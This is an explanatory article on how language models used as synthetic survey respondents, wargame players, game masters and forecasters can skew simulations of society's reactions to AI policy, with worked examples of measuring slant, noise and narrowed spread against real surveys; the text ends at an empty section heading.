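# Systematic biases when language models simulate society's reactions to AI policy

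## How language models simulate society, and what counts as a bias

Simulating society with a language model means having the model write what people and institutions would say or do about an event, then using the result as a guide to how real ones would react. In AI policy, the event is usually a proposed law or an accident. For example, a ministry may want to know how voters would react to a licensing rule for the most powerful AI systems, or a company may want to know what its staff and regulators would do in the week after its product hurt someone.

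People have long studied such questions without models, through surveys and through exercises in which participants play assigned parts in an invented crisis. These exercises are usually called "tabletop exercises" or "wargames", though a wargame need not involve a war. AI companies hold them about themselves. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the companies are preparing for a public backlash after an AI disaster. OpenAI replied that its "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which describes people talking to each other (Wilkins, 2026, *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*). Such an exercise can take an afternoon and a dozen busy participants, so few organizations can hold it often. A language model can go through the same exercise hundreds of times overnight,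 but those runs are weaker evidence than they appear to be if their errors all lean the same way.

### Where the answers come from

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. Because the picks are random, the same question can get a different answer each time.

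The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pre-training, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text, such as web pages, books, news and forum posts, and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text better. A farmer's letter to a local newspaper continues differently from a union lawyer's brief, and a model cannot predict both well unless its predictions depend on who is writing. One model can therefore stand in for many kinds of people, because a description of a person at the top of the text changes how the text is likely to continue. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers, ratings and scored tasks. This stage turns a model that continues text into a polite assistant, and shapes its manner, its values and what it refuses to do.

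Pre-training and post-training can each skew a simulation. Pre-training text overrepresents people who write a lot and contains very little about weeks when a government did nothing. Post-training favors a helpful, considerate tone, which may persist when the model simulates someone unhelpful and inconsiderate.

### Four roles

The simplest role is the synthetic respondent, a language model that answers a survey as a person with a given description would. The model receives the description (say, a 58-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican), a question and its answer options, then chooses an option, sometimes with a reason. Researchers can simulate an opinion poll by repeating this with a few thousand descriptions that together match the population. A digital twin is a synthetic respondent that researchers build from a real person's earlier answers or interview.

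A player decides what one actor in an exercise does. Given the situation so far and the actor's goals and character, it returns a move, usually in free text. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a November 2025 game in which the institute tested an AI adversary on NATO defense attachés in a hypothetical Arctic crisis. The design of such an adversary covers a state's strategic objectives, the institutions that influence it, its thresholds for escalation and the constraints of the situation. The adversary should produce specific actions that reflect a single national intent over time.

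After the players propose their moves, the game master, a person or a model, decides what happens in the world. The game master uses all the moves and the story so far to write the next part of the story. For example, the talks might fail, the recall might go smoothly, or a newspaper might get hold of a memo.

A forecaster receives a question about a real future event, a deadline, a rule for settling the question, and often some recent news. It returns a probability, such as a 35% chance that the legislature passes the bill by the end of June. Its quality depends on calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often the events happen.

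Designers often combine these roles. *Scaling wargaming for global catastrophic risks with AI* describes a chatbot to which a user submits an action. A "Forecaster" model generates several possible outcomes with a weight for each, the software samples from them, and a "Game Master" model turns the result into a narrative. This makes it easier to look for bias, because a person can inspect the numerical weights, whereas the odds are only implicit in the story when a single model writes it directly from the moves.

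If one model both plays the actors and referees them, the same bias can enter twice. A central complaint in *Position* (Matlin, 2026), a paper on strategic wargames, is that the model's language settles "both what an actor attempts and what becomes simulated reality". One failure Matlin lists is escalation through adjudication, in which the referee's account of events can intensify the conflict whatever the players intended. Matlin concludes that no wargame of this kind should inform policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, a structured argument for its safety that outsiders can check. Builders of such systems tend to be more hopeful.

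### Snow Globe, from scenario to post-game analysis

Snow Globe is a program from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works for US intelligence agencies. Hogan and Brennen (2024) published its design and code in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*. Snow Globe handles games in which a player may respond with anything possible in real life, whereas most earlier automated wargames gave the computer a fixed menu of moves.

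The system has three kinds of component. The "control" runs the game and acts as game master if the game needs one. "Players" answer for the actors, and each can have a persona, a written description of its point of view. A "team" collects answers from several players and has a designated leader merge them into one. A running record, the "history", contains everything that has happened so far. The designer can give players different histories, so that one actor lacks information another has. A human can take over any player or the control through a web page that displays the prompts the model would otherwise receive.

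Hogan and Brennen demonstrate two games, one of which is HAIWIRE, an open-source tabletop exercise about things going wrong with AI. Participants respond to a randomly drawn incident, then to a series of random "injects", which are prewritten turns in the plot. In the simulated version, a single model plays the whole management of a technology company. In their printed example, the company's chess-playing robot has fractured its seven-year-old opponent's finger at a tournament. The control sends the model the history, any persona, and a question, by default "What action or actions do you take in response?"

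The model proposes a six-point plan. The company apologizes immediately and supports the child's medical treatment, studies the video footage, recalls the robot if it finds a defect, trains its staff, keeps everyone informed and works on safer robots. In the inject that follows, employees are furious because most of them learned of the accident online or from outsiders. The model responds by proposing open forums and a role for staff in analyzing incidents. It also proposes regular press releases and social media updates, even though the employees were angry about getting the news that way.

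Hogan and Brennen consider this answer well-rounded because it covers the human and institutional sides as well as the technical one. But the company also responds as if it had no lawyers, insurer or budget, and nobody stalls or blames the tournament's organizers. A single game can't establish a bias. If a hundred games all went this way and real managements behaved worse, though, the simulation would mislead anyone using it to learn how companies act after an accident.

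HAIWIRE hardly needs a game master, since the next inject comes from the deck regardless of the player's answer. The other demonstration does need one. In it, two invented countries, Azuristan and Crimsonia, dispute a province, and each leader writes a plan without seeing the other's. The game master is then instructed to "weave these plans into a cohesive narrative" of the following month. Real crises also include events that no leader ordered, such as riots, and Hogan and Brennen found that they could produce these by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt.

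In the printed example, both leaders have a peaceful persona and plan for talks, trade and restraint. In the narrative that follows, leaders of the province defect, foreign governments threaten sanctions and ethnic tension flares up elsewhere in both countries. Some of that trouble probably comes from the model and some from the instruction to include unexpected consequences, since these are usually bad in stories. A designer can bias a simulation this way without noticing. Removing the instruction would not solve the problem, because a crisis in which everything goes to plan is also unrealistic. Hogan and Brennen argue that the model's habit of making things up, a nuisance elsewhere, is what allows an open-ended game to work at all. They also report cases where it goes too far, as when the narrative contains plans that no player made.

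After the last move, the control answers preset questions based on the game's history, or a user can question it in a chat. The questions may be narrow ("Was a lawyer consulted at any point?") or broad, such as what lesson the scenario holds. A small group of people takes twenty minutes or more to play HAIWIRE, while the simulation finishes in under a minute on a consumer graphics card. The code page for *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* includes an AI-incident exercise as an example to run.

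*Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a later game, held in April 2025, in which six people worked with AI assistants on a response to a geopolitical scenario. The assistants ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and had personas such as Pacifist, Aggressor and Tactician. The players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5, and all who answered the survey agreed that their assistant "seemed accurate". Three-quarters credited the assistant with helping to reach their goals. Since three-quarters of six is not a whole number, some players evidently did not answer. The impressions of so few players are weak evidence that the assistants were accurate.

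Two observations from the testing before that game are more useful here, and they show different faults that need different names. Mistral 7B, a small model, often leaned toward diplomatic negotiation even when its persona called for something else. The larger GPT-3.5 did so less. The team also built a "personalized" assistant for each participant from a survey of preferences, but these assistants behaved surprisingly alike. Brennan and colleagues suspect that their survey and the way they wrote personas were among the causes.

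### A game master for millions

One project on AI itself would hand over even more of the referee's work. The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has run a tabletop exercise on the arrival of very powerful AI more than 30 times. Over four hours, 8 to 14 people play roles such as the US president or the head of a leading AI company. The exercise starts in an imagined April 2027, when a US company has just built an AI that outperforms human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. All runs include cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a third world war.

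In 2025 the group advertised for a developer to build an online version. According to *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, language models could play the other characters, so nobody from the team would need to facilitate, and the group hoped the game would eventually have millions of players. The advertisement does not use the term "game master", but without a human facilitator, software would have to decide the result of each move, and language models would be part of that software. No public version seems to have followed. In April, the project's director, Kokotajlo (2026), wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the team was mostly working on its next big scenario.

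Although the plan has not been built, it shows how one model's bias could affect many people. Human facilitators differ from one another, and one who has run 30 games may start to wonder why there are always cyberattacks. If a single model referees a million games, its bias affects every player, and a player who sees only one game is unlikely to notice it.

### Slant, noise and spread

Measuring a simulation's error requires reference data, which are the human answers, human play or real events to which the simulation is compared. The signed error is the simulated value minus the reference value, so its sign shows whether the simulated value is higher or lower than the reference. If 60% of synthetic respondents support a law and 45% of real people do, the signed error is +15 percentage points.

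A systematic bias is an error that points in the same direction on average across many runs. Noise is random variation from one run to the next. Mistral 7B's lean toward diplomacy looks like a systematic bias, though it was measured against the persona, not against human play. The look-alike assistants are closer to narrowed spread, where simulated answers vary less than real people's even if the average is right.

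A hypothetical example shows the difference between the two faults. Suppose that 100 real people rate a proposed AI licensing law from 1 (strongly against) to 5 (strongly in favor), and that two simulations each produce 100 answers.

| Answer | Real people | Bunched simulation | Shifted simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, strongly against | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 25 | 55 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 25 |
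| 5, strongly in favor | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |

The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average. The bunched simulation has a signed error of zero, but its spread is less than half of the real one. It includes none of the 30 strong opponents, the people an analyst would most need to know about to predict protests against the law. The shifted simulation has the correct spread, but its average is off by +1.0. In it, 55 of 100 people favor the law (answers 4 and 5), compared with 25 in reality, so an unpopular law appears to have majority support. Detecting both kinds of error requires checking both the average and the spread.

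Noise is the easier problem, because more runs reduce it. The signed error of a single run is *b* + *e*, where *b* is the slant and *e* is noise with mean zero and standard deviation *s*. Averaging *n* independent runs shrinks the noise to *s*/√*n* but leaves *b* unchanged. In the shifted simulation, the true value is 2.5 and *b* = +1.0. If the simulated average varies from run to run with *s* = 0.4, one run will usually land within two standard deviations, between 2.7 and 4.3. The average of 16 runs will usually land between 3.3 and 3.7, and that of 1,600 runs between 3.48 and 3.52. The extra runs make the wrong answer look more precise and give the analyst less reason to doubt it.

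Hogan and Brennen ran the Azuristan game with two kinds of persona, "doves" who put peace first and "hawks" who would start a war for their goals. They ran it 20 times for each of three pairings. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run of 20 with two doves, in 4 with a dove in Azuristan and a hawk in Crimsonia, and in 14 with two hawks. A standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying two-hawk rate is about 48% to 86%. A few thousand more runs would show how often this model writes a war with these prompts, to within a couple of percentage points, but they wouldn't show how often two such leaders would fight one.

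Hogan and Brennen warn against putting much faith in the raw probabilities. They rely instead on the comparison between settings, in which more hawks led to more war. This is the safer use of a simulation, because a slant that adds the same amount to every setting cancels out when settings are compared. The slant does not cancel out if its size depends on the setting, as it may here. The hawk personas contain the words "starting a war", so the comparison partly measures how well the model follows instructions.

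Noise can be useful, because real crises could go several ways and an exercise is partly meant to show the range of outcomes over many runs. But treating the middle of that range as the likely future is a problem when nobody has checked it for bias.

### Three suspected slants

People who simulate reactions to AI policy have reason to suspect three slants in particular. Each is a hypothesis that could be false for a given model and prompt.

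Dramatic escalation is the suspected tendency of models, as players or as game masters, to escalate a conflict faster than people would in the same scenario. Pre-training could well produce this tendency, since news and fiction are full of crises that got worse. But the cause is unsettled. League and Dawson (2026) ran a wargame with AI players, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* they answer the title question with "We Don't Know". Models also don't always escalate more than people do. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a Taiwan Strait game in which the humans kept escalating while the AI played defensively.

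Much of what people have written about intelligent machines, in both novels and serious warnings, ends with the machines out of control. A model asked what follows an AI accident may continue that story. If so, simulated AI accidents should lead to worse outcomes than equally serious accidents with another technology, by more than the facts justify.

A model that is too optimistic about regulation would simulate laws that work better than real ones do. The legislature would pass the bill, companies would comply, and the harm would go down. Post-training could encourage this bias, since an assistant trained to be constructive may portray regulators and companies as constructive too. Researchers can test for it by comparing the results of simulated laws with the record of real ones.

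These slants can partly cancel out within one simulation, so the total may look fine. In another invented case, the true chance of a second serious AI incident within a year is 20%, and a new law would cut it by a tenth, to 18%. A simulation that overestimates both the risk of an incident and the effect of regulation puts the chance at 40% without the law and 20% with it. Comparing only the final figures gives a signed error of +2 points, which may seem acceptable, but the simulated benefit of the law is 20 points when the real benefit is 2.

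## Checking simulated opinions against real surveys

The synthetic respondent is the easiest of the four roles to check, because pollsters have already recorded many real people's answers. The checks so far mostly agree that models often come within a few percentage points of the true overall figure on familiar political questions. Models are much worse at estimating what particular groups think, and they have made large errors on questions that pollsters rarely ask. Both weaknesses matter for simulating the public's reaction to an AI law, which usually requires estimates for particular groups on a new question.

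Researchers call this use of a language model "silicon sampling", a term that the web page *synthetic respondents* credits to Argyle and colleagues (2023). Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organization, notes that some companies now ask an AI what people would think instead of asking them.

### Building a synthetic sample

The analyst starts from a survey that records each respondent's traits as well as their answers. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) took each person's age, sex, race, highest degree, region, political views and party from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The analyst then turns the traits into a persona, which must leave out the answer being tested and anything that reveals it, so a test of political views can't use a persona described as conservative.

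The model then answers the survey's own question. Some replies fit none of the options, and the analyst should report how many, since dropping them changes the sample. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model Chen and colleagues tested, gave unusable replies 85% of the time in one set-up.

The next step is to weight the responses. No poll reaches a perfect cross-section of the population, so pollsters give people from underrepresented groups slightly more weight and others slightly less. Each synthetic respondent gets the same weight as the person it copies. Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, used this method on 1,500 pairs of human and synthetic answers. It compared the overall percentages, then the percentages within groups such as African Americans and young people, and then each person's answer with their copy's.

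The human answers can be wrong too. Cheap online polls that anyone can join attract bogus respondents, who click through for the reward. In Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), one of three screening methods, matching people to voter files, made the results less accurate by removing genuine respondents. Randomly recruited panels are safer. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* surveyed 5,119 members of such a panel in February, with a margin of sampling error of 1.6 points. Sampling error in a survey like that could explain a one-point difference from a simulation, but not a 12-point difference.

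### Four measures

The most common measure is the signed error in the overall percentage, which can be zero even when a simulation gets every group wrong. For example, if a population is half conservative and half liberal, a simulation could overstate one group's opposition to an AI licensing law, understate the other's by the same amount, and still match the poll's overall result.

| | Conservatives opposed | Liberals opposed | Everyone opposed | Variation explained by ideology |
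|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 55% | 45% | 50% | 1% |
| Simulation | 95% | 5% | 50% | 81% |

The overall figure is exactly right, but the errors for the two parties are +40 and −40 points. Anyone relying on the simulation would expect the parties to oppose each other over a law that actually splits each party evenly.

The last column shows eta-squared, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between groups. With two equal groups, the variation between them is the square of half the gap, which is 0.05² = 0.0025 for the real people and 0.45² = 0.2025 for the simulation. The total variation is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in both rows, so eta-squared is 1% for the real people and 81% for the simulation. Chen and colleagues subtract the human value from the model's and call the difference a stereotyping index, which would be 0.80 here.

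When a question has more than two answers, the analyst should also compare the whole distributions. The earth-mover's distance is the average number of steps along the scale that people would have to move to turn the simulated answers into the real ones. In the earlier licensing example, the bunched simulation had the right average but too little spread. Matching it to the real answers requires moving 30 people from 2 to 1, 20 from 3 to 4, and 10 from 4 to 5. That makes 60 steps for 100 people, or a distance of 0.6. The shifted simulation has a distance of 1.0. The measure detects both faults but doesn't show which one is present.

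A model's accuracy at predicting individuals' answers means little without a baseline. If 90% of people hold one view, always guessing that view is right 90% of the time. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) therefore reports the proportionate reduction in error, (*E*₁ − *E*₂)/*E*₁, where *E*₁ is the number of mistakes from always guessing the majority answer and *E*₂ is the number the model makes. If the majority guess gets 40 people in 100 wrong and the model gets 28 wrong, the reduction is 12/40, or 30%.

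Chen and colleagues set a harder standard by comparing language models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with the same traits. They fit the table on half of the survey respondents and test it on the other half. A language model that can't beat the table adds nothing to what can be predicted from the traits alone.

### The early promise and the first objection

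Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backstories of real participants in the American National Election Studies and asked how each had voted for president. According to the online review *AI-generated survey data*, the model's answers correlated with the real votes at 0.90 to 0.94 across three elections, where 1 is a perfect match. The simulated answers were also related to one another in much the same way as real people's answers. The result started a field of research, but predicting presidential votes is an easy test because most Americans who identify with a party vote for its candidate.

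Bisbee and colleagues (2024) made the first strong objection, finding that a model could reproduce overall results and still get the links between people's traits and their opinions wrong. Its answers varied too little, changed when the company updated the model, and got worse when the persona left out party and ideology. Shor and colleagues say that later papers have generally cited this work as an example of how well language models reproduce overall opinion.

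### Right totals and wrong groups

Shor and colleagues ran the largest comparison of models. Their paper is an unfinished draft, with 18 models reported in the abstract and about 30 in the tables. They built personas of more than 17,000 American respondents to a 2021 election survey and asked each persona 30 policy questions on subjects such as abortion, guns, immigration and trade.

The best models were useful as a rough guide. Gemini 2.0 Flash's estimates of support were off by 8 points on average and by 30 points on its worst question, and it correctly identified the majority position on 25 of the 30 questions. The weakest models were off by about 24 points on average. When predicting individuals' answers, the commercial models made about 31% fewer mistakes than simply guessing the majority answer.

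The errors within parties were much larger. Shor and colleagues examined GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, in the most detail. Its average error was 10 points for the whole sample, 18 for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. The average across the three groups, weighted by size, is about 21 points, roughly twice the error for the whole sample, where errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as in the licensing example. Republicans had the largest median error in all but one of the models.

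Some sellers of synthetic respondents suggest using them for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Shor and colleagues reject this, citing Black Republicans as an example, but their figures are less clear than their conclusion. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was 27 points for Black Republicans, slightly lower than for Republicans as a whole. But it correctly predicted which side the majority took on only half of the questions, compared with 80% for all Republicans. The survey included just 121 Black Republicans, so its percentages for them are uncertain by several points.

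The best-known finding in the draft is that the order of the facts in a persona can change the result. Shor and colleagues shuffled the order of 200 respondents' traits 100 times without changing the wording. Simulated support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41% across the shuffles. On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest results were at least 10 points apart. These are the extremes of 100 runs, and the standard deviation across shuffles was only 1 to 4 points. Some of the variation may also be ordinary randomness in the model's answers. Still, an analyst who writes one persona template and runs it once can't tell where in the range the result falls. The test used only GPT-3.5 Turbo, so newer models may vary less.

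Chen and colleagues' benchmark, published in July, has fewer respondents but a better baseline. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on about 100 respondents per question. Ten questions came from the General Social Survey and 16 from a version of the World Values Survey covering 63 countries. On the American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time. The best language model tied with it, and a simple regression reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, while the models were right between 17.0% and 24.9% of the time when asked for a single answer.

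This doesn't contradict the 31% improvement that Shor and colleagues found, since their baseline always guesses the majority answer and ignores traits. A program that used only each party's usual answers would also beat that baseline. Both results fit a model that has learned what groups are like but has little further information about the individual each persona describes.

The simulations also exaggerate the differences between groups. Among real Americans in Chen and colleagues' data, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% in the simulations. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% of the variation in the real data and up to about 67% in the simulations. Chen and colleagues also found that the simulated gaps between groups were two to four times too large, and that a team using the simulation to find the group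 with the most extreme view on a question would have chosen the wrong one in 50% to 72% of cases.

Pew Research Center reached a similar conclusion with digital twins. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) adds that the synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew has a stake in this question, since its work consists of interviewing people and it holds that speaking to the public is essential to measuring opinion. But Chen and colleagues, who have no such stake, found the same exaggeration with other data.

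A model could produce both exaggerated differences between groups and near-unanimous answers by giving every member of a group that group's typical answer. This removes the disagreement inside each group, so groups look polarized when their typical answers differ, and the whole country appears to agree when those answers are the same.

### Asking for percentages instead of people

The most encouraging results come from asking the model to estimate what percentage of a group would choose each option, instead of having it play one person at a time. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two methods with GPT-4o-mini. They used 84 policy questions and 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology, for 1,680 combinations. In the one-person method, the model answered each question 20 times as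 a member of each group and explained its reasoning each time.

Asking for percentages gave a distribution closer to the real one in 77% of the combinations. It also nearly fixed the narrowed spread. On average, standard deviations were 0.42 too small with the one-person method and 0.04 too large with percentages. Part of this difference comes from the design, since 20 answers from the same three-trait persona are likely to be similar. But Chen and colleagues, who used a different persona for each respondent, also saw a large improvement from asking for percentages. On the American questions, the gap between the simulated and human distributions, measured from 0 (identical) to 1, fell from 0.06–0.09 to 0.01–0.02.

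For a simple poll, an analyst should ask the model for percentages. This method is less helpful in an exercise that needs simulated people to talk to each other or change their minds. It also doesn't remove the stereotyping, which Chen and colleagues found with both kinds of prompt. Gong and colleagues add that the model may have seen summaries of their survey's results, since the survey came out in March 2023 and the model's training data run to October 2023.

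### Digital twins

A model given a persona of seven traits may produce a stereotype, but more detail about the person might let it simulate an individual. Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) interviewed more than 1,000 people for two hours each, gave the transcripts to a model, and tested the resulting simulated "twins" on the General Social Survey. The twins' relative accuracy was 85%, meaning their accuracy was 85% of the rate at which people repeat their own answers when asked again later. For instance, if people repeat 80% of their answers and the twins match 68%, relative accuracy is 68/80 = 85%. The adjustment is fair because a twin can't be expected to match a person's answers more consistently than the person does.

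Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, raise two doubts about this figure. The interviews aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of the survey participants had already answered in them. The General Social Survey is also famous enough for its results to be in the training data.

Peng and colleagues ran a larger test on new questions. They started from a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans had answered over 500 questions about their personality, thinking skills, economic preferences and background. They made a twin of each person by putting all of that person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt. Then they invited the real people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on topics ranging from sharing misinformation to buying luxury goods.

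The accuracy score is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their simulated twin's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the score is 0.83.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
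| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The 500 answers, which took people almost two and a half hours to give, improved accuracy by 0.002 over 14 demographic facts, which is within chance, but the correlation did improve. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. A model that knows only their background answers 3 for both. The twins might answer 3 and 5, which is just as far off but puts the two people in the right order. Twins may therefore be more useful for finding out who would be more worried about something than for finding out how worried people are.

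An earlier test of twins from this dataset reported 72% accuracy and 88% relative accuracy. Accuracy didn't fall in the new studies, but they also tested simpler personas, and a model that knew nothing about the person scored nearly as well. The personal data therefore added little accuracy. The same could be true of the 85% for interview-based twins, although a two-hour conversation may also reveal more about someone than 500 survey answers do.

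The twins' answers varied less than the real people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average was off by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only ten real people. A pollster can reduce sampling error by asking more people, but adding twins doesn't help because their error is systematic.

More detailed personas can make a slant worse. DAPLab, a Columbia research group with some of the same members, reports that adding detail to personas led to more progressive results, an effect it calls a "blue-shift".

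### Familiar questions and new ones

A model can answer a much-polled question by repeating published results, without simulating anyone. Its training data contain thousands of reports of the president's approval rating, often broken down by party, age and race, so it can give the typical answer for a person of a given party and age. The data contain no such reports for a bill introduced last week. Accurate answers about presidential approval are therefore weak evidence that answers about the bill will be accurate, even with the same model and prompt.

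Peng and colleagues found evidence of this. People tend to stick with a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment described in textbooks, but none in a new experiment designed to produce it. If they had been reasoning like people, they should have shown the effect in both, so it is more likely that they recognized the classic experiment.

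Verasight's tests show the same divide in opinion polls. For *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the firm built the strongest synthetic poll it could. It came within about 2 points on approval of Donald Trump and on which party people would vote for in Congress, but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. For *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, Morris and Leff asked other researchers to submit questions, then put them to 2,000 US adults and a matching synthetic sample. The synthetic answers failed to match the human ones on both political and non-political subjects. Letting outsiders write the questions is a reasonable safeguard, because Verasight's business might lead a reader to suspect it of choosing questions that make synthetic polls look bad.

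Elections are a cleaner test, because nobody can train a model on a result that doesn't exist yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic polls with same-day averages of ordinary polls in 14 Senate races this November. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the parties, which counts large misses more heavily, was 8.3 points for the synthetic polls and 6.4 for the averages. That gap is fairly small, but Senate races suit a method that depends on party loyalty.

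Good results aren't limited to Americans or English. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared synthetic answers with a Chilean survey and found accuracy above 90% on questions about trust. How impressive that is depends on the baseline. If nine in ten people distrust an institution, a program that always answers "no trust" is right 90% of the time. Questions about trust in institutions are also among those that pollsters repeat most often.

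Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. In Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, switching to GPT-5 and adding information to the personas sometimes reduced accuracy, with an 11.3-point error on immigration. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1. In Shor and colleagues' tables, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash have the same median error for the whole sample, about 7 points, but for Republicans the error is 33 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 25 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chen and colleagues found that the more capable models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one. The best models available now are newer than all of these, so they need their own tests and shouldn't be assumed to be more accurate.

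Stable results aren't a substitute for comparing simulated opinions with real surveys. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarizes a study in which Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with both real people and synthetic samples. The synthetic samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing the human ones.

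### Simulated opinion on AI policy

Few people have been polled on most AI policy questions, such as licensing for powerful models or who should pay when an AI agent causes damage, and many have no settled view. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a June survey in which 60% of US adults were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Large shares were unsure what effect AI will have on healthcare. Synthetic respondents are rarely unsure. Peng and colleagues' twins answered questions with correct answers almost perfectly, even where the real people did not. A simulated public may therefore debate the details of a bill that most of the real public has never heard of.

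Public opinion also changes over time. Yam and colleagues report that young adults have become more pessimistic since 2022 about how AI will affect patients' health. Eugenie Park (2026) describes a similar rise in their general concern about AI in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. A model that learned about young people from older text may portray them as too enthusiastic, and the error will grow until someone retrains it. Adding recent polls to the prompt might help if the model's simulated opinions then shift in the same way as people's actual views, which needs to be checked separately.

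Relying on party is a particular risk when simulating reactions to AI policy. Opinions on abortion and guns have split along party lines for decades, so a model that answers from party membership can reflect a real division. But if the parties have not taken sides on an AI bill, the model may show a division that doesn't exist, as with confidence in banks. An adviser could then drop the bill as hopelessly partisan or aim a campaign at the wrong voters.

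Peng and colleagues also found biases more relevant to AI policy. Their twins accepted hiring by algorithm more readily than the real people did, found targeted online advertising less intrusive, and were more favorable to government regulation of fees and surcharges. On an AI licensing law, a bias toward technology would probably lower simulated support, and a bias toward regulation would raise it. An analyst can't tell from these findings which effect would be larger, and so can't correct the result by guessing the direction of the error.

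Researchers can check and correct a simulated result by asking a random sample of real people the same question. A sample of 400 has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is small enough to reveal a 12-point error like Verasight's. The sample is much less informative about subgroups. If 60 of the 400 are young adults, the margin for them is about 13 points, so the check could miss a large error in the simulated opinions of the people whose views are changing.

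## Checking how simulated people react to news and arguments

A simulation can match people's current opinions and still be wrong about how news or an argument would change them. Suppose that 45% of both the public and the synthetic respondents support an AI licensing law. An AI company then publishes its case against the law, and real support falls to 41% while simulated support falls to 21%. Comparing the simulation with polls from the week before would not have revealed this error.

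Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found only a weak correlation between how closely simulated answers resembled human ones and how accurately the simulation estimated the effect of an intervention. Choosing the model, prompt or target population with the most realistic answers could even make the estimates less accurate. This mismatch was larger for behavior than for attitudes, and Li and Ji suspect that models infer what people will do from what people think. Adjusting personas until they match a poll may therefore not improve predictions of how people will react.

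A simulation that gets people's starting opinions wrong might still be informative about how they react to a message. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) compares such simulations to convenience samples, groups of people whom researchers recruit because they are easy to reach. These groups can differ from the general public and still respond about as strongly to a message. Starting opinions and reactions therefore need separate tests.

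### Match, overshoot, reversal and rigidity

The shift, written Δ, is the answer after the news minus the answer before it. Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, sort simulated shifts into four outcomes by comparing them with the human shift. In the licensing example, they could look like this:

| | Support before | Support after | Shift | Simulated shift ÷ real shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
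| Real people | 45% | 41% | −4 | |
| Match | 45% | 40% | −5 | 1.25 |
| Overshoot | 45% | 21% | −24 | 6 |
| Reversal | 45% | 51% | +6 | −1.5 |
| Rigidity | 45% | 45% | 0 | 0 |

Each failure would mislead the ministry behind the law differently. With overshoot, one critical report appears to doom the law, and the ministry may withdraw it or pay for a campaign that will achieve far less than the simulation predicts. With reversal, the company's attack seems to increase public support for the law, so the ministry might welcome the attack. With rigidity, nothing anyone publishes seems to change opinion, so the ministry doesn't prepare a reply.

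The ratio in the last column becomes meaningless when real people hardly change their opinions, because it divides by a number close to zero. An analyst should therefore also report the signed error of the shift.

### The deliberative polling diagnostic

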